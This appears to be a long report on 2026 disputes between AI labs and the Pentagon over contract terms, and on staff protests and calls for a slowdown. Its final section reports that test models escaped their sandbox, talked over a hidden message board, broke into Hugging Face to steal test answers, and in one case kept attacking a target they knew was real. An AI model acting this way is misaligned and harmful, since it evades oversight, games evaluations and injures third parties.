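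Two days later Amodei answered that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because the Pentagon would be treating the company as a danger to national security and Claude as essential to it. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

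He made the designation formal on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, emailed him about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Officials who feared sabotage by Anthropic would be unlikely to come that close to signing a contract with it, so the email suggests that the designation was at least partly a way to bargain with the company or punish it.

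### Anthropic's staff and its founders

There is little evidence that employees caused the refusal. In Lin's account of the negotiations, only Amodei and the head of policy, Sarah Heck, speak for Anthropic, and Lin mentions no staff petition or threat to resign. Amodei had argued in an essay that January for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments. Anthropic told the court that giving up its limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

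Amodei attributed Anthropic's refusal to conviction. In a memo to more than 2,000 employees, which soon leaked, he wrote that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's deal because "they cared about placating employees, and we actually cared about preventing abuses", according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Slams Sam Altman For 'Straight-Up Lies' In Pentagon Deal*. The memo is poor evidence of OpenAI's motives, because Amodei was angry at a rival and flattering his own company, but it does suggest that he did not see his own decision as a concession to staff.

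Employees could have influenced Amodei without protesting. Anthropic had recruited people partly for their commitment to its mission, and he must have known that many would be appalled if he signed. If he refused partly to avoid a revolt, outsiders would have seen no sign of staff pressure. But nobody has published evidence that this worry affected his decision. On the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, Anthropic also dropped its earlier promise to halt training, so a committed workforce had not been enough to make the company keep that promise.

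OpenAI is a rough comparison. Many of its employees wanted the same two limits, but its leaders signed anyway. The founders' convictions are therefore a likelier explanation for Anthropic's refusal than staff pressure, though staff support made the refusal easier to sustain. Investors, by contrast, wanted Anthropic to de-escalate, The Decoder reported.

### Two designations, two courts

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March, in separate courts.

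| | Law behind the first designation | Law behind the second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, from 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

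Lin found that once the military has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The government conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other company's. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, largely because of the company's criticism in the press. Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, and that Hegseth had no power under the 2010 law to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

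The appeals court applied a broader statute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports the court's reasoning that the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic could train one to refuse tasks the military considers lawful. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law covers manipulation of a product whatever the motive. It also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

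Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception and subversion, and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced limits on how customers used its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree "to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably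 grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The penalty has hurt Anthropic less than it feared. The company presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Yet by April, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were reportedly deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model, and the designation did not stop the company's share offering in November. A smaller company, or one that sold mostly to the government, might not have survived the same penalty, and its leaders would have to consider that before siding with objecting staff.

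### What OpenAI signed

Before the deal, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was seeking a Pentagon contract with the same limits Anthropic wanted, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Decoder. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI said the contract had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's.

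Some of these guardrails were technical. OpenAI would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety filters, and have staff with security clearances involved in the work. If the arrangement works as described, it has an advantage over Anthropic's, because OpenAI could check for itself whether the military was using the models in prohibited ways.

The contract's wording was weaker than the list of red lines suggested. It allowed the Pentagon to use the models for "all lawful purposes". It banned using them to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or the department's own policy required human control. It also banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but defined this by reference to existing legal authorities. That would not stop the government from buying personal data from brokers and feeding it to AI systems, which legal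 experts told Nolan is allowed under existing law and could in practice amount to mass surveillance.

OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so the Pentagon could not escape the limits by loosening them later. This addresses future changes to those laws and policies but not the gaps in existing ones, which Amodei had complained about. OpenAI also argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the cloud-only rule prevents. This argument is less reassuring for a weapon that stays connected to a data centre.

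### The backlash and the amendment

Some customers boycotted ChatGPT, and employees criticised the deal. Altman apologised for what he called the "sloppy and opportunistic" handling of the deal and approached Michael to reopen the terms. On 2 March OpenAI published two new clauses that bar the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that it buys. OpenAI said the Pentagon had also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the models. A day later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had not yet formally signed the new language.

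The clause on purchased data addressed the most specific criticism. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the original wording had "left legitimate questions unanswered" and that the update dealt with them, though he added that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies (TechRadar). But the new text forbids only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, and a search aimed at a foreigner can unintentionally collect data on many Americans. The update did not change the "all lawful purposes" wording or the weapons clause.

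According to The Intercept (2026), OpenAI's muddled messaging that week raised further doubts about how far it would go to please the government. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Nolan that the contract seemed to give some guarantee against certain kinds of mass surveillance. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of the contract, and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

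The backlash very likely led OpenAI to amend the contract. OpenAI had defended the original terms in detail on 28 February and had no other obvious reason to reopen them two days later. It is harder to say how much staff influenced the decision, because customers and outside critics were objecting at the same time. Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance* reported that Altman announced the changes in a memo to employees before posting it publicly, so he evidently cared what they thought. The Pentagon also had little to lose by agreeing, because it had said all along, according to OpenAI, that it considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it.

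The best-known resignation came several days after the amendment, too late to affect it. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior hardware and robotics manager who had joined OpenAI from Meta in 2024, said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". The Decoder (2026) later clarified that she was not a researcher and did not lead robotics engineering. OpenAI could probably replace her more easily than the people who train its main models, and the contract did not change further after she left.

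### Rival employees act together

Before Anthropic's deadline, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". It had more than 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and eventually nearly 1,000. The signers asked their leaders to put aside their differences and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for mass domestic surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

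The letter also had a tactical purpose. The signers believed the Pentagon was trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in", and wrote that this worked only "if none of us know where the others stand" (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). Some invented numbers show why that matters. Suppose a lab would lose $500 million by refusing alone, since the Pentagon could punish it and buy from a rival, but only $50 million if every lab refused. Signing would cost it $100 million in lost staff and customers. If *q* is the probability that the other labs hold out, refusing is the cheaper choice when

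50*q* + 500(1 − *q*) < 100

This requires *q* to be above about 89%, so the lab's leaders would have to be nearly certain that their rivals would also refuse. A letter can raise *q* by showing that the rivals' staff are resisting too, and it can make signing look more expensive. If leaders expected signing to cost $300 million, they would refuse whenever *q* was above about 44%.

Nearly 1,000 employees signed the letter, but the decision was up to their chief executives. Altman made his deal on the day Axios counted the first 200 names. People at Google then knew that at least one rival had agreed to a deal, and Google accepted similar terms that spring.

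The second joint action came hours after Anthropic sued, when more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting the company. They warned that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. They signed in a personal capacity, even though their employers stood to gain business from Anthropic's exclusion. Their request was also much easier to meet than the letter's, since it did not require Google or OpenAI to turn down a contract. The appeals court also received briefs from retired military officers, 149 former judges, technology trade groups and Catholic theologians, but it ruled for the government.

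Rivalry between the companies' leaders strained this solidarity. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" and called Altman's public statements "straight up lies". People who had sympathised with Anthropic objected, pointing out that many OpenAI employees had signed letters backing Anthropic's red lines, and Amodei apologised for the memo's tone (Fortune (2026)).

### Should a supplier or its staff decide?

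Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His statement was abusive, but there was a serious argument behind it. Voters choose the president and Congress and can remove them, but they have no such control over Amodei or the engineers who sign open letters. When a supplier forbids a military use that the law allows, it substitutes its own judgement for that of people who answer to the public.

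The Pentagon also worried about relying on Anthropic during operations. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders suggested that officials call the company in real time to ask for exceptions to a red line. He also cited an Anthropic executive who questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, reportedly the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that he had no objection to that use. Even so, a commander can reasonably want to know before an operation starts that no supplier will raise doubts about it halfway through.

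This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to punish Anthropic for refusing. Anthropic did not stop the military from doing anything, since officials had a replacement the same day and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI company.

"Any lawful use" also lets the executive branch decide wherever Congress has not legislated, as with AI analysis of purchased data. Amodei agreed that private companies could not keep settling such questions in the long term and that Congress must set the limits, but noted that Congress was slow to act (Fortune (2026)). He and Hegseth disagreed about what a company should do in the meantime.

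The democratic objection grows stronger as more people and companies refuse. If one engineer declines a task or one company declines a contract, the government still has other options. If every frontier lab had refused, as the signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" hoped, the labs' employees would have helped deny an elected government something the law allowed. The signers could answer that they wanted only two limits, and that the government has legal means to override a refusal if it thinks the use is essential. Hegseth had threatened to use one of them, the Defense Production Act, but chose the designation instead.

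## Google's Pentagon contract, 2026: an attempt to work through a few irreplaceable people

Google was still negotiating its own classified contract when OpenAI signed with the Pentagon in February 2026. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried for two months to keep the company from accepting "any lawful use" terms. He failed and resigned, then described the campaign in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026).

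Press reports confirm the public parts of Turner's story, including a petition, a court brief and the main terms of the contract. He is the only source for the rest. He quotes private remarks only with permission, and he warns readers that they cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations. He also guesses at what colleagues did when he wasn't there to see it, and some of his criticism of them depends on those guesses.

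### Why Turner looked for one person

Turner's campaign began after officers of the Department of Homeland Security shot dead two people, Renée Good and Alex Pretti, in January 2026. He learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies within the department, and he wanted those sales to stop. When the Pentagon pressed AI companies to drop their limits on military use, he expanded the campaign to include Google's military work.

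He expected little from a petition, since Google had already ignored a large one about immigration enforcement. In May 2024, about 200 DeepMind employees, some 5% of the staff, signed a letter urging the lab to drop its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. They asked for a review of how military clients used DeepMind's technology and for a new governance body, but Google took no decisive action, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*.

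Turner thought mass resignation would be equally useless. He judged that Google would not care if 100 research engineers quit, because a few people who are very hard to replace drive the work at an AI company. At first he thought he might need ten of them, then decided that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and joint leader of its Gemini project, could be enough on his own. Dean had been Google's 30th employee and had publicly criticised the immigration authorities. Turner believed that Dean's departure could wreck Gemini, and that Sundar Pichai would respond to that risk more readily than to a speech about ethics.

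Relying on one person also avoids a weakness of coalitions. Turner pointed out that Pichai could offer the senior members of a group retention bonuses of, say, $15 million. If a few accepted, the others would doubt that leaving could achieve anything. Suppose ten researchers plan to resign together, each has a 20% chance of accepting a bonus, and the plan fails if two or more accept. The plan would survive about 38% of the time, while a single researcher with the same chance of accepting would refuse the bonus 80% of the time. But a plan that depends on one person fails if that person is unwilling, and Turner did not know whether Dean would ever threaten to leave.

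Turner wrote to Dean in February. Dean suggested he email Pichai, Demis Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business. None of them replied, but Dean agreed to meet Turner for lunch a few weeks later.

### A petition, a court brief and nervous officials

On 25 February, the day after the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, Turner was in Paris at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. He asked the association's founder, Stuart Russell, to speak out. Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned for years against autonomous weapons, called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" from the stage and said the association would probably poll its members about making a statement. According to Turner, it never held the poll or made a statement. Its interim director gave him several reasons, including that the association needed more time and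 that Anthropic had by then made its own statement.

Turner also began organising inside Google. He urged colleagues in a DeepMind discussion channel to "stand strong with Anthropic", and more than 125 people reacted with a heart. He understood that Google discouraged organising through large channels, so he noted the names of those who reacted and wrote to them privately. Within a day or two, about 250 employees of DeepMind and Google's research division had signed a petition asking Dean to do "everything in your power" to stop a deal that crossed Anthropic's red lines. Turner wanted Dean to know that staff would support him if he acted.

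The New York Times reported that many signers also opposed warrantless surveillance of people in other countries but left this out to improve their chances. Turner later regretted asking for less than he wanted before any bargaining had begun.

In March, after Turner approached him, Dean signed the court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner says he was responsible for eight of the brief's 18 signatures from DeepMind. Dean's signature put a senior executive publicly on Anthropic's side while Google stayed silent. Turner also urged Google's lawyers to file a brief in the company's name, arguing that the government could otherwise use the same threat against Google in every later negotiation. Google did not file one, though Microsoft did.

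On 18 March the New York Times reported, in a passage Turner reproduces, that some people at the Pentagon were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after protests. A former official said the Google signatures on the brief had added to the concern, and that some in the administration feared the company could "bow out again".

The Maven protest still had some influence eight years later because it had given Google a reputation as an unreliable military supplier. Pentagon officials' reluctance to work with Google may have delayed the new contract but did not prevent it. It may also have made the terms harsher, since officials who feared that Google would back out had a reason to deny the company a veto. There is no direct evidence that they bargained this way.

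### The 25-page proposal

Turner expected that if Dean confronted Pichai, Pichai would ask what it would take to keep him. A vague answer could lead to a contract that only looked better, so Turner took holiday to write a 25-page proposal with two limits:

- Google's AI would not be part of systems that select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each attack. Defences against incoming munitions were exempt.
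- It would not turn bulk data into intelligence on individuals, of any nationality, who were not already specific subjects of investigation.

Google would not accept "all lawful use" as its standard. If a customer insisted on the phrase, Google would ask for the legal memos explaining why each intended use was lawful, and then decline any use that broke its own limits. A neutral auditor would check compliance with the limit on weapons.

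Under Turner's proposal, the chief scientist would appoint seven senior staff to a review body that would advise on contracts. The cloud division would hold two of the seats, and the body could delay a deal for up to ten days. Executives could overrule it, but a yearly report to all AI staff would reveal that they had. Turner designed this to make the body harder to weaken quietly than Google's 2018 AI Principles had been. He also included provisions he was prepared to bargain away, such as a right to take disputes to the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet. An expert on the military use of AI told him the proposal was "actually pretty good".

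Turner met Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the review body. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner does not disclose what else they discussed. On 1 April Turner messaged Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff assess the proposal. One of them sent him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said he would not hear back for months. The Pentagon had given its AI contractors until 8 July to accept "any lawful use" terms, so Turner pressed the two senior staff for a decision and offered to fly to London to answer questions. By his account, they read the message and never replied.

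Nobody openly rejected the proposal, and Turner acknowledges there may have been a legitimate complication he did not know about. But an employee with no authority over contracts had no way to make anyone decide, even after DeepMind's chief executive had asked for an assessment.

Throughout March, senior managers assured Turner that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. He wrote a memo explaining why he thought they would, citing Google's large share of government contracts, its exposure to antitrust cases and its record of complying with the government when less was at stake. He was right about the outcome. The managers may have believed what they told him, but anyone who trusted them had less reason to object before Google signed.

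### What Google signed

Google signed the agreement at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, according to a source quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A company spokesperson said Google had amended an existing contract. Turner found out from a group chat late that night. The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026).

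One clause covers the two uses that Anthropic had refused to allow, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In it, both sides agree that the military "should not" use the system for either without "appropriate human oversight and control". In a contract, "should not" normally expresses a preference rather than the duty imposed by "shall not", and experts told Nolan that the clause puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. The exception for oversight weakens the clause further, because it appears to accept both uses with "appropriate" oversight.

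Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions by the government, as Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* also reported. It must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock of LawAI interpreted this to mean that Google must remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful.

| | Google, April 2026 | OpenAI, as amended in March 2026 |
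|---|---|---|
| General rule | "Any lawful government purpose" | "All lawful purposes" |
| Domestic surveillance | "Should not" happen without appropriate oversight | Bans intentional surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | "Should not" happen without appropriate oversight | Banned only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Safety filters | Google helps to adjust them at the government's request | OpenAI keeps control |

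Bullock told Nolan that Google's contract lacked even the partial guarantee against surveillance that OpenAI's seemed to offer. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence said that, on the available evidence, Google's terms were "strictly weaker". That evidence is incomplete because OpenAI published only selected parts of its contract and most of what is known about Google's comes from a leak.

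Google's managers reassured staff that the Pentagon was getting only "API access" to commercial models. An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Normally those requests go to the supplier's servers, where the supplier can check them for misuse. Turner thinks the term is misleading here because he supposes that the military runs Gemini on isolated servers that send nothing back. If so, Google could not tell whether anyone was following the "should not" clause.

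Turner also raises a safety problem that would exist whatever the customer's intentions. Developers can check a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a task, for signs that it is deceiving its users. Google's specialists could not do this on an isolated military network, and Turner doubts that trained military staff would do it instead. He is guessing about how the classified system is set up, but the guess is plausible because such networks have to be separate from the commercial cloud.

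An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current models were too large and slow to run on a drone. He worried more that once companies had handed over general-purpose AI with so few limits, they would find it hard to tighten the terms for more capable systems.

### The April letter

That weekend, employees were also collecting signatures for an open letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. Reported signature counts differ mainly because the number kept rising. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that the letter had more than 560 signatures when staff published it, hours before news of the deal broke. Turner, who signed it, puts the number at over 600. The anonymous researcher who spoke to Nolan is the only source for a later count of about 1,000 by 4 May.

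More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The signers argued that rejecting all classified work was the "only way to guarantee" that Google did not become associated with harmful uses. This demand went much further than the two red lines in the February petition. Turner did not think it was the right line to draw, but preferred it to having none.

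Google signed the contract at about the time staff published their letter, so the letter had little chance of changing the decision. According to Nolan's source, many employees did not know about the negotiations because Google never clearly told them that it was negotiating or had signed. In a memo afterwards, Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to do so. It said publicly that it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

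In 2018, Google employees rejected the argument that rivals were doing military work too. By 2026 that argument was stronger, because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic had shown what might happen to a company that refused. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal and that xAI would have supplied its models anyway. He thinks Google should then have turned down the contract, and that a refusal by such a large company could have encouraged others to refuse.

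### The drone contest

Google did withdraw from another military project that year. In February it dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop technology for voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although its entry had been among the successful submissions. Bloomberg, as quoted by Turner, reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review, but Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing".

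Google withdrew on 11 February, two weeks before the petition to Dean, so Turner's campaign against a military deal cannot have been the cause. If the review was decisive, Google's internal process could still stop a project whose purpose was obvious. The official explanation may also be partly true, and the public record does not show how much each factor mattered.

Turner credits the review of the drone contest but argues that review cannot do the same for the classified contract. Reviewers knew the contest involved drones. The classified contract allows "any lawful government purpose", and the Pentagon does not have to tell Google about each new use, so reviewers may never see the uses most likely to worry them.

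### The pledge and the seat at the table

In 2018 Dean, Hassabis and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg signed the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge, as did DeepMind itself. The pledge's 5,218 signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. Turner hoped to hold Dean to this promise. Turner believed a signatory could not keep it and go on working for Google after an "all lawful use" deal.

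Whether the contract breaks the pledge depends on what counts as support. A signatory could say that Google is selling a general-purpose model, not building a weapon, and that failing to forbid a use is different from helping with it. Turner answers that Google is supplying a military that wants such weapons, and has given up the means to find out how its model is used and the power to object. He thinks a signatory has three honest options: explain publicly why staying is consistent with the pledge, renounce the pledge and say why, or resign. The first would at least have given other employees an argument to examine. But the pledge gave nobody the power to demand an explanation, and signatories made it before they faced a specific customer or penalty.

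Hassabis has defended working from within Google. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised that the lab's AI would not serve military purposes, and Hassabis later tried to give DeepMind a separate legal structure with a semi-independent board. Pichai refused. In the book *The Infinity Machine*, Hassabis says he came to doubt such structures. He argues that a board probably would not do the right thing "when it came to the crunch", and that people who write strict rules years in advance will probably set the wrong limits. He decided instead to earn the trust of Google's leaders, so that he would be "at the table" when a safety issue came up.

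Anthropic's experience partly supports his point about rules, since its thresholds for halting training turned out to be much vaguer than it had expected. But Turner replies that an executive with a seat at the table faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency and stronger reasons to give way. The executive holds equity, has friends among the other executives and may see the company as part of his identity. Turner adds that Hassabis had a seat throughout the negotiations, and Google still accepted terms close to the worst Turner could imagine.

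Hassabis may have prevented something worse, or helped stop the drone project, and outsiders would not necessarily know. His case is therefore hard to disprove, but employees also have little reason to rely on it. Having a say in decisions is most useful as a safeguard if the person who has it is willing to refuse or leave, and can tell others what he was unable to prevent.

Hassabis told an interviewer that Google's principles had not changed, because the company had always weighed benefits against harms. Turner objects that a principle is a commitment made in advance so that people cannot talk themselves out of it later. Hassabis's claim is also hard to reconcile with the February 2025 post he co-wrote, which announced revised principles that no longer ruled out weapons work.

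Turner's criticism of Dean is weaker. He infers from the lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to resign. But the Pentagon was demanding the same freedom from every supplier, so Dean could have made the threat and still not won binding limits. The plan may have failed because Dean did not use his leverage, or because losing even Dean would have hurt Google less than a fight with the government.

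### The people who left

Turner resigned after Google signed the contract. He did not move to a competitor, and he turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. When he published his essay, he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, had said that management had "lost its moral compass". Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reported Mayrhofer's resignation in June.

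Dean left in August to start a company with three other leading AI researchers from Google. He said that Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep them, but that they wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up. No public evidence links his departure to the Pentagon contract. Turner welcomed the departure as honouring the pledge, though he acknowledged that he did not know Dean's motive. Pichai's efforts support Turner's original judgement that Dean was unusually valuable to Google, but they do not show that Pichai would have given up the contract to keep him.

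Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer in London, used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after Google announced the contract. She had joined in 2023 to help electricity grids route power more efficiently. Google's work for Israel also troubled her. She resigned in October and urged colleagues to "stay human" (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

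Liguori also made public a clause in DeepMind's employment contract that bars researchers for life from sharing negative opinions about the lab. By early November, staff were objecting to terms that could silence them after they left, Spider's Web reported in *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026). By December, DeepMind was looking to amend existing contracts, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026). Liguori's resignation seems to have helped win a concession on speech, as publicity had at OpenAI in 2024, but the concession did not require Google to give up any military work.

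### Organising in London

Other DeepMind employees chose the collective approach that Turner had thought ineffective. On 5 May, UK staff asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. They wanted to end the Israeli and US militaries' use of Google's AI, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). They also wanted Google to restore its pledge against weapons work and set up an independent ethics body.

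The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* (2026) reported that 98% of DeepMind's UK workers had voted to unionise. Google told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize" at that stage. Both accounts can be true if only existing union members voted and Google meant a formal ballot of the whole workforce. The 98% figure is therefore poor evidence of how many staff supported the campaign.

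After refusing union recognition that month, Google offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Morningstar. In November it agreed to let Prospect, a different union, recruit in its UK offices. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) explained that a new law had given unions a right to enter workplaces. Union access could help staff find sympathetic colleagues without relying on Google's internal channels.

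At the start of December, the formal ballot had not yet been held. If the union wins, it will negotiate for about 1,200 people in London. Steinhorn says organisers still want a right to refuse work, particularly on technology that automates killing. DeepMind argues that the union could bargain over issues such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts or technologies employees work on. If DeepMind is right, a union win would not oblige the company to discuss the military work that prompted the campaign.

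A union could still make other forms of pressure easier to organise. Liguori argues that Google could not withstand a strike by the people who maintain Gemini, because the system needs constant work. Turner had dismissed strikes in January, partly because he doubted he could organise one. If more than a thousand members acted together, a strike would not depend on one executive's courage. But Liguori said the staff were not close to striking.

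## Calls for a slowdown, 2026: a letter from 1,300 employees and one public resignation

In July 2026 more than 1,100 people who worked at the leading AI labs called on Washington, in an open letter, to support work on ways of slowing AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed it. Six weeks later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Coxon and the letter's signers were worried about how fast the labs were making AI more capable, whereas the protesters at Google had mostly objected to particular customers. Making AI more capable is the core of a frontier lab's business, and much harder for it to give up than a contract.

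### What the signers asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that the leading companies thought they could be close to automating the research that improves AI, and that AI systems might then improve faster than people could learn to understand or control them. It said that the world might need to "buy time", but that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the means to slow everyone together. The letter therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

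They did not describe these tools. Experts quoted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) said the labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance for verifying a slowdown and holding every company to the same rules. Some suggested an international agreement similar to those on nuclear arms control.

The signers did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one. Some news reports, including ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), missed this distinction. Some signers went further in their comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who left in 2024, wanted the labs to start designing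 ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

The letter had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. It had more than 1,200 the next day and eventually 1,324, the figure quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

### The break-ins that alarmed staff

A week before the letter, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking ability in a closed environment, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the supporting software to reach the internet and then, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers.

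According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that a model had reached the internet without permission and was using an improvised message board to communicate. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the message board or understand its importance, and testing resumed. The break-in at Hugging Face followed within days. OpenAI acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. Whether or not the team reported what it saw, the company had no reliable way to get that information to the people who could have stopped the tests.

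OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, when it first saw signs that Claude models had reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three cases in which the models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were offline, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the test environment connected. In the most serious case, a model recognised that its target was real and continued the attack.

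Anthropic published these findings two days after the letter and later found a fourth case, from January. Meta disclosed a similar incident in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

The Hugging Face break-in probably explains why so many people signed, since Nolan found that it had caused widespread alarm in the labs. But the idea behind the letter was older than the break-in. In June, Anthropic had published research arguing that its models already wrote most of its code and that the world lacked the tools to deliberately pace this acceleration. David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs a nonprofit, guessed that many signers felt "a general sense of uneasiness" with several causes.

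### A protest that management joined

The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* addressed their letter to the US government, whereas Google's employees had addressed theirs in 2018 to their chief executive. The signers included many executives to whom staff would normally complain. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and senior figures at Meta and Google DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had not signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024, also signed. The next day Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

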